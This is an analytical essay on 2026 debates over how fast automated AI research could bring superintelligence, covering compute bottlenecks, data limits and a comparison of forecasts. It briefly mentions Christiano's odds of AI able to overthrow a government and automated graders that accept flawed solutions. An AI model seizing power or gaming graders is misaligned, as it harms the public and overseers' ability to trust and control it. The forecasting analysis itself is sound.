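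The calculation for Patel's one-year timeline assumed that extra researchers can always partly make up for scarce computing power. Ege Erdil questions how much they can. In conversation with Patel, he described a "software-only singularity" as a loop in which AIs make ever more efficient use of a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed non-synthetic data. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident in it. His example was ten years of progress in six months, so the twentyfold pace he doubted is considerably faster than Patel's sixfold pace.

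How much fixed compute matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor can replace experiments. A common way to write this is

software progress = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ),

where L is labor and E is experimental compute, both relative to their old trends. The weights come from Greenblatt's formula, which is the special case where σ equals 1. The table keeps experimental compute on its old trend. Patel's year needs software to progress nine to twelve times as fast as before.

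| Elasticity of substitution | Software speed-up with 100 times the labor | Software speed-up with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 11 |
| 1 | 12.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 35 | No limit |

If the elasticity is below about 0.75, automated researchers could not reach superintelligence within a year, no matter how many there were or how well they wrote code, because they would spend most of their time waiting for results. If it is 1 or higher, a large company could get there within a year.

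Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity by fitting two versions of the model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could randomly give teams different amounts of labor and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Even good answers would cover only a doubling, while Patel's scenario involves roughly a hundredfold increase in labor.

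Better algorithms can ease the shortage of computing power. If a new training method halves the computing power needed to test an idea, the same processors can test twice as many ideas. This helps less if the informative experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and nobody outside the companies knows how often they do.

AI researchers also need processors to run on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. By Greenblatt's formula, moving half of the processors from experiments to AI researchers would slow software progress by 27%, not counting the work those researchers would do. More capable AI also brings in revenue that pays for more processors, but Cunningham and colleagues expect such wider economic feedback loops to be slower, so they would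 add little within a year.

### Lambert's lossy loop

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AIs will automate much of the engineering and basic research at AI companies, but he doubts that this will make each generation of AI a bigger improvement than the last. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

His main reason is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. During his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, researchers were excited about AutoML, software that searches automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

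Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven progress of this kind can produce only a short spurt of improvement. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process to 5 units reduces the total from 100 to 55, making training about 1.8 times as efficient. Cutting it to zero would only double efficiency, and any further gains would have to come from the process that AI can't improve.

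Patel can answer that an AI as good as the best human researchers could, by definition, balance many goals at once. If today's methods can't produce such an AI, the compressed year won't begin. Lambert's point about narrow research is therefore a better argument against an automated researcher arriving soon than against fast progress after it arrives.

Lambert's point about large numbers of agents does apply to the compressed year. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and someone has to direct them. Lambert writes that many researchers can use three or four agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes is a good counterexample, because about 10,000 agents worked on one proof and benefited from each other's partial results. But they had a precisely stated goal, and people helped to direct them. Automated researchers would have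 to set each other's tasks in a field where Lambert says the targets are much less clear.

Lambert also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes how much adding workers can speed up a job when part of it can't be shared out. For research to go twelve times as fast, steps that stay at their old speed could take up no more than about 8% of the original time. Long training runs could take that much time, and so could executives deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of processors. Lambert considers the delay from executives permanent but fairly minor. Even with all these limits, he thinks AI could become able to replace most remote workers.

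### Skills without practice data

An accelerating loop would still not guarantee superintelligence in Patel's sense. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into research. AI could therefore get better at AI research faster and faster while improving much more slowly at law or nursing.

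In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) explains why this might happen. He argues that AIs become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies have no record of how people do most kinds of work. Programmers left billions of lines of code, which are the work itself, but for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of start-up funding. He compares training on such text to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games.

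The usual reply is that future AIs will learn from far fewer examples. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Patel that weaknesses such as data inefficiency will "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates. Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement in learning doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. He adds that the industry has a weak record of learning more from the same data, because better data seems to explain most of the gains in efficiency. Patel's own study of pretraining found much the same, which fits poorly with his forecast. Automated researchers can filter web pages very well, but filtering doesn't help where no records exist.

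Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. A simulator needs a reliable test of success, and automated graders often don't provide one. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test, and programming is one of the easier fields to check. He thinks some of the information in markets doesn't exist until people choose what to buy. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless within minutes because the other players do things he hadn't foreseen.

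Reed's argument is strong against an AI that leaves the laboratory already expert in everything, but weaker against one that leaves as an excellent learner. People manage to do many things for the first time without records of thousands of earlier attempts, because they can adapt. Reed responds that developers can't perfect such a learner without testing it on a wide range of real problems. He may be asking for too much, since a learning method that worked on hundreds of unfamiliar games, scientific simulations and software projects would probably work reasonably well in an office too. AI companies can also learn from real use, as Cursor already does by retraining its model on users' responses every few hours.

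Reed's argument casts doubt mainly on the date. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would start most jobs as a gifted trainee, but it would have to match experts with decades of practice. Many copies could pool their experience in customer service or accounting, where thousands of cases finish every day. They would gain much less in work where results arrive slowly, such as running a long clinical trial or, to use one of Reed's examples, winning a presidential election. Patel's bar is the best human expert in every field, so even a few slow fields could delay superintelligence past 2030, after AI had overtaken people at most other work.

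## The debates behind the change, and how other forecasters compare

Patel credits the change to about three months of debate, on and off the podcast, and to watching AI advance in fields where results can be checked. Only the podcast conversations are on record. The first came out on 11 August, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast feed. Patel had released *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* just four days earlier, so his old preoccupation with continual learning was still recent.

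### Ryan Greenblatt, 11 August

Patel came to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* sceptical of runaway progress, because he had expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to hold it back. Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thought automating AI research would bring four or five years of progress in a single year.

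Patel divided the case into three claims that all had to hold: AI research was checkable enough to train AI on, automating it would compress years of progress into one, and the resulting AI would be able to do any job. His tests for the third claim included whether the AI could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics and improve production at the chipmaker TSMC.

For the first claim, Greenblatt proposed training models on many small research tasks, such as using eight processors to train the best possible model the size of GPT-2. He expected the skill to carry over to real research fairly well. Patel imagined a hundred such tasks turning a "GPT-7.5" into a GPT-8 that was an amazing researcher. He also called progress in mathematics a "huge intuition pump". This was in August, four weeks before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, so he already had in mind the comparison at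 the centre of his November essay.

Patel doubted that AI could develop new theory. He said it had found counterexamples but had produced nothing like group theory, and that AI research had needed ideas such as scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with size and data. Greenblatt replied that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly, which isn't true of the deepest ideas in mathematics. He thought AIs were more likely to lack intuition about the details of experiments. When Patel suggested that the easy ideas would be gone by 2030, Greenblatt said this could be right.

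Patel still wondered why, if the problem needed intelligence, the many researchers trying to make models reason in 2022 took so long to succeed. Greenblatt blamed bugs, badly chosen settings and a shortage of computing power, which can cover up both. He thought more skilled labour would have helped too. The question is also hard for Patel's account of the transformer, because anyone who thinks it could have been found in 2015 has to explain why so many able people missed it.

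On the third claim, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* quotes Patel doubting that an AI could learn to do what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs did "without the relevant world data". Mowshowitz, who wrote that commentary, thought Patel was realising during the conversation that he would have to change his view. Patel himself went less far, writing that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that the speed-up was plausible. He thus accepted the second claim as possible but left the third open.

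Greenblatt's dates were not especially early. His median was 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research and about 2033 for AI that beats people at any job, although he expected the second to follow the first within about a year. These figures are consistent if there is some chance of a much longer gap, which pushes the second median back. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the gap is a year and a 20% chance that it lasts decades, the second milestone reaches a 50% probability a year after the first reaches 62.5%. If the first reaches 50% in 2030 and 62.5% in 2032, the second reaches 50% in 2033, three years after the first.

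### From Dylan Patel to Noam Brown

The conversation with Dylan Patel on 25 August was mostly about money and chips. Two weeks earlier, Dwarkesh Patel had been debating whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) would happen. In the notes to *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he wrote of laboratories shifting their computing power "as RSI draws near".

Dylan Patel's figures bear on whether automated researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. He put the cost of computing power at $10–15 million per megawatt and said Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. At that peak, a megawatt serving customers could pay for itself and two to four more, before salaries and other costs. The supply of processors limits how many a laboratory can buy, but he expected AI companies to keep taking a growing share of them.

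On 11 September, Patel asked John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill for the most likely technical reason that 2036 would not be full of superintelligences. Schulman is chief scientist at Thinking Machines, Millidge is chief technology officer at Zyphra, and O'Neill runs model training at Baseten. Millidge imagined AI that excels at any task that people turn into a test but never copes with the real world, though he thought this unlikely. Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He thought the cycle might repeat more often than expected, because models that write far more code than a person still don't make that person 100 times more productive.

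O'Neill wondered how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the next step needed a quite different idea, current models might fail to find it, however many were running. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Patel asked whether that idea would be harder to find than everything discovered since 2012. Patel thought it would be strange if deep learning did not produce AIs that dominate people at research, particularly in the next few years. Greenblatt had made the same case to him a month before.

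He also used an analogy with chess, where programs' ratings had risen steadily since the 1980s, yet human experts went from always winning to never winning. Under the standard rating formula, a player's expected score rises from about 9% when rated 400 points below an opponent to about 91% when rated 400 points above. That 800-point gain takes 16 years at 50 points a year and two years at 400 points a year. The analogy makes a reversal believable, but its speed depends on how fast AI is gaining on human researchers.

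One of the better arguments against Patel came from the same conversation. O'Neill distinguished research with a clear target from open-ended research, where nobody can name the target in advance. Schulman recalled that people in OpenAI's early days doubted that lower prediction error would lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the error that noise would swamp them. They were wrong, but their doubt shows that even the measure Patel trusts most was not an obvious target. Patel himself suggested that there might be another such target that AIs would not foresee. He responds to this worry in his November follow-up with unfamiliar video games and other tests.

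At the end, the guests forecast when AI would surpass the best human experts at all mental work done on a computer. Schulman said three to four years, Millidge about five and O'Neill five to ten. Schulman thought AI research would be relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics, a view close to Patel's present one. O'Neill thought automating AI research was roughly equivalent to superintelligence because so much work requires continual learning, which is closer to what Patel believed in December 2025.

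Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create o1 and now works on multi-agent systems, appeared on 17 September in *Agent swarms, alignment, & recursive self-improvement*. Patel told him he was "shocked by the scale of cognitive effort" behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The agents had used 130 billion tokens, which Patel equated with one person thinking full time for 4,000 years. The agents ran for about 440 working years in total, so they must have produced text about nine times as fast as Patel assumes a person thinks, which is consistent with the "10 times human speed" in his essay.

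He was surprised that dividing the work so widely had not wasted more of it. Brown said that many agents are less efficient than one agent thinking for longer, because none of them has the whole context, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. He added that there was not yet very good science on scaling to so many agents. Patel's compressed year depends on how well that scaling works, because a company can run fewer useful researchers if they get in each other's way.

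### Other forecasts

Three days before Patel's essay, the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

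Paul Christiano gave his odds three days after the essay, in Patel (2026), *We could be 12 months away from AIs*. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil gave theirs to Patel on 27 November. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave an earlier forecast in *Automating AI Research*, written in May. All dates in the first column below are in 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability |
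|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May | AI research with no humans involved | By the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Greenblatt, 11 August | Full automation of AI research | 2030 or 2031 | 50% |
| Greenblatt, 11 August | AI that beats people at any job | About 2033 | 50% |
| Schulman, 11 September | Better than top experts at all mental work on a computer | 2029 to 2030 | Not given |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | "Likely" |
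| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Top-expert-dominating AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Patel, 13 November | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Not given |
| Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | Within a year | About 1 in 3 |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
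| Kokotajlo, 27 November | More competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Erdil, 27 November | More competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |

Clark's milestone is a system that could plausibly build its own successor. In one way it is the easiest to reach, because the system would not have to match the best human researchers, as Patel's automated researcher would. Clark thinks even an uncreative AI could build its successor, only more slowly. But the system would have to do so without any people, whereas a company could use Patel's automated researcher and still have people choose the projects.

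Top-expert-dominating AI is the nearest equivalent to Patel's superintelligence. Christiano's one in three is for something stronger, AI "much better than humans at almost everything", so it is a bolder forecast than one in three would be for Patel's milestone. Erdil's two dates are for different events, because he thinks full automation will probably arrive by a slower route than a runaway loop. The 20% comes from Patel's notes to the episode, and Erdil's own range was slightly lower.

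Christiano, like Lifland and colleagues, assumes in his forecast that nobody deliberately slows development much, whereas Patel states his forecast without that condition. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent superintelligence within the year, Christiano's estimate would fall from one in three to one in four.

Patel's date is later than the AI Futures Project's and close to Schulman's. Greenblatt, the guest who argued with Patel most directly, gave a date about three years later than Patel's while persuading him, so Patel did not simply adopt Greenblatt's view. Greenblatt spoke before METR's assessment, though, and may also have changed his estimate since.

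### How independent the forecasts are

Several people reached similar dates within three weeks, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as their biggest single source, Patel cites it first, and Mowshowitz describes many of the month's revisions as responses to it.

Statisticians have a simple way to discount such agreement. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and any two have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

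n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Six forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent forecasts, and with a correlation of 0.2 they are worth three. Nobody knows the real correlation here, but if METR's estimate is too high, several of these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

Thomas Larsen, who helped Patel with the essay, also co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Larsen's help doesn't make Patel's reasoning worse, but Patel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's are weak confirmation of each other.

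The AI Futures Project got similar dates for the superhuman researcher from several methods. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave 2027, as did extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated. Extending the speed-ups reported by staff gave mid-2028. The methods differ more in their calculations than in their evidence, since they all extrapolate from the same short period of rapid progress.

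The group also adjusted its main forecasting model. From METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI, the group inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% even in the model's most aggressive version. The group then kept only the runs that matched 1.7, and the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027.

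That procedure takes METR's estimate as given. To reach even odds, someone who really believed a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times as likely if that speed-up were real as if it were not. METR's assessment may not be that strong, since its staff would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. Lifland and colleagues reasonably say that the model was wrong and deserved little weight, but they have not settled on an explanation. Until they do, it is hard to know how far to trust the repaired version.

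Some forecasts of short timelines predate METR's assessment. Clark based his 60% estimate on public evidence, including a test in which models speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the training 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Schulman gave his estimate of three to four years in September. Patel was already arguing in that conversation that AI would soon dominate research, so he can't have got the idea from METR, though the assessment may have made him more confident about the date.

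In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz observes that, timing aside, Christiano describes much the same world as he might have in 2016, so his general picture does not come from recent events. His urgency is newer, and he said it had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks". He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

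Researchers at the leading companies also share an experience that outsiders don't. Lambert was often surprised to hear top researchers say that AI would be better than them at their jobs within a few years, and he concluded that they were watching models improve enormously at engineering. They are well placed to see that improvement, but their views on whether the models will become generally superintelligent are not independent evidence, because they have all watched the same tools improve.

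### Updating too fast or too late

Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly, and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He recalls people posting that METR's results made them feel physically ill. He suspects that forecasters react strongly to signs of fast progress and barely notice contrary evidence, such as Google DeepMind's return to the frontier.

Probability theory offers a way to test this. A consistent forecaster can't expect their estimate to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have changed it. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by some date a 40% chance, and sees a 10% chance that a report will raise this to 80%. They must then expect their estimate to fall to about 36% if it doesn't. So large moves towards earlier dates are legitimate if many small moves towards later dates happen in between.

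The AI Futures Project's record is mixed on this test. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the large change followed in November. Three moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way, so the pattern is only weak grounds for suspicion.

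Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that many people are correcting an earlier failure to update and "should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He says the companies had already described how fast they were moving, and asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives this some support. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Errors in the same direction for that long suggest that most people should have revised their forecasts sooner. But these were forecasts of what AI would do within months, so their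 excessive caution doesn't establish that superintelligence is three years away.

The two complaints are compatible, since a person can ignore the companies for months and then overreact to one report. People also had a legitimate reason to wait for METR. AI companies benefit when investors believe that their research is accelerating, so an outside assessment should move anyone who had discounted their statements. Mowshowitz's charge partly applies to Patel, who was still a sceptic in August even though AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Tadepalli's charge applies less to him than to people who changed their minds in the week of METR's assessment.

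Williams defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is progressing quickly, doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete and doesn't assume that human abilities are beyond machines. A general reason for doubt remains, because "crazy things rarely happen" and superintelligence within a few years would bring the largest and fastest change in history. That is a good reason to start from a low probability, though this reasoning has failed before on narrower questions. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI won gold by then.

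Williams broadly sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments are about speed and scale. Recursive self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, and superintelligence more uneven, but the proponents could still be right about the direction. He knows of no argument that rules out either, so he thinks sceptics have to plan for the possibility that the proponents are right. Erdil, whose odds are less than half of Kokotajlo's, agreed with him that a plan is needed even at the lower odds.
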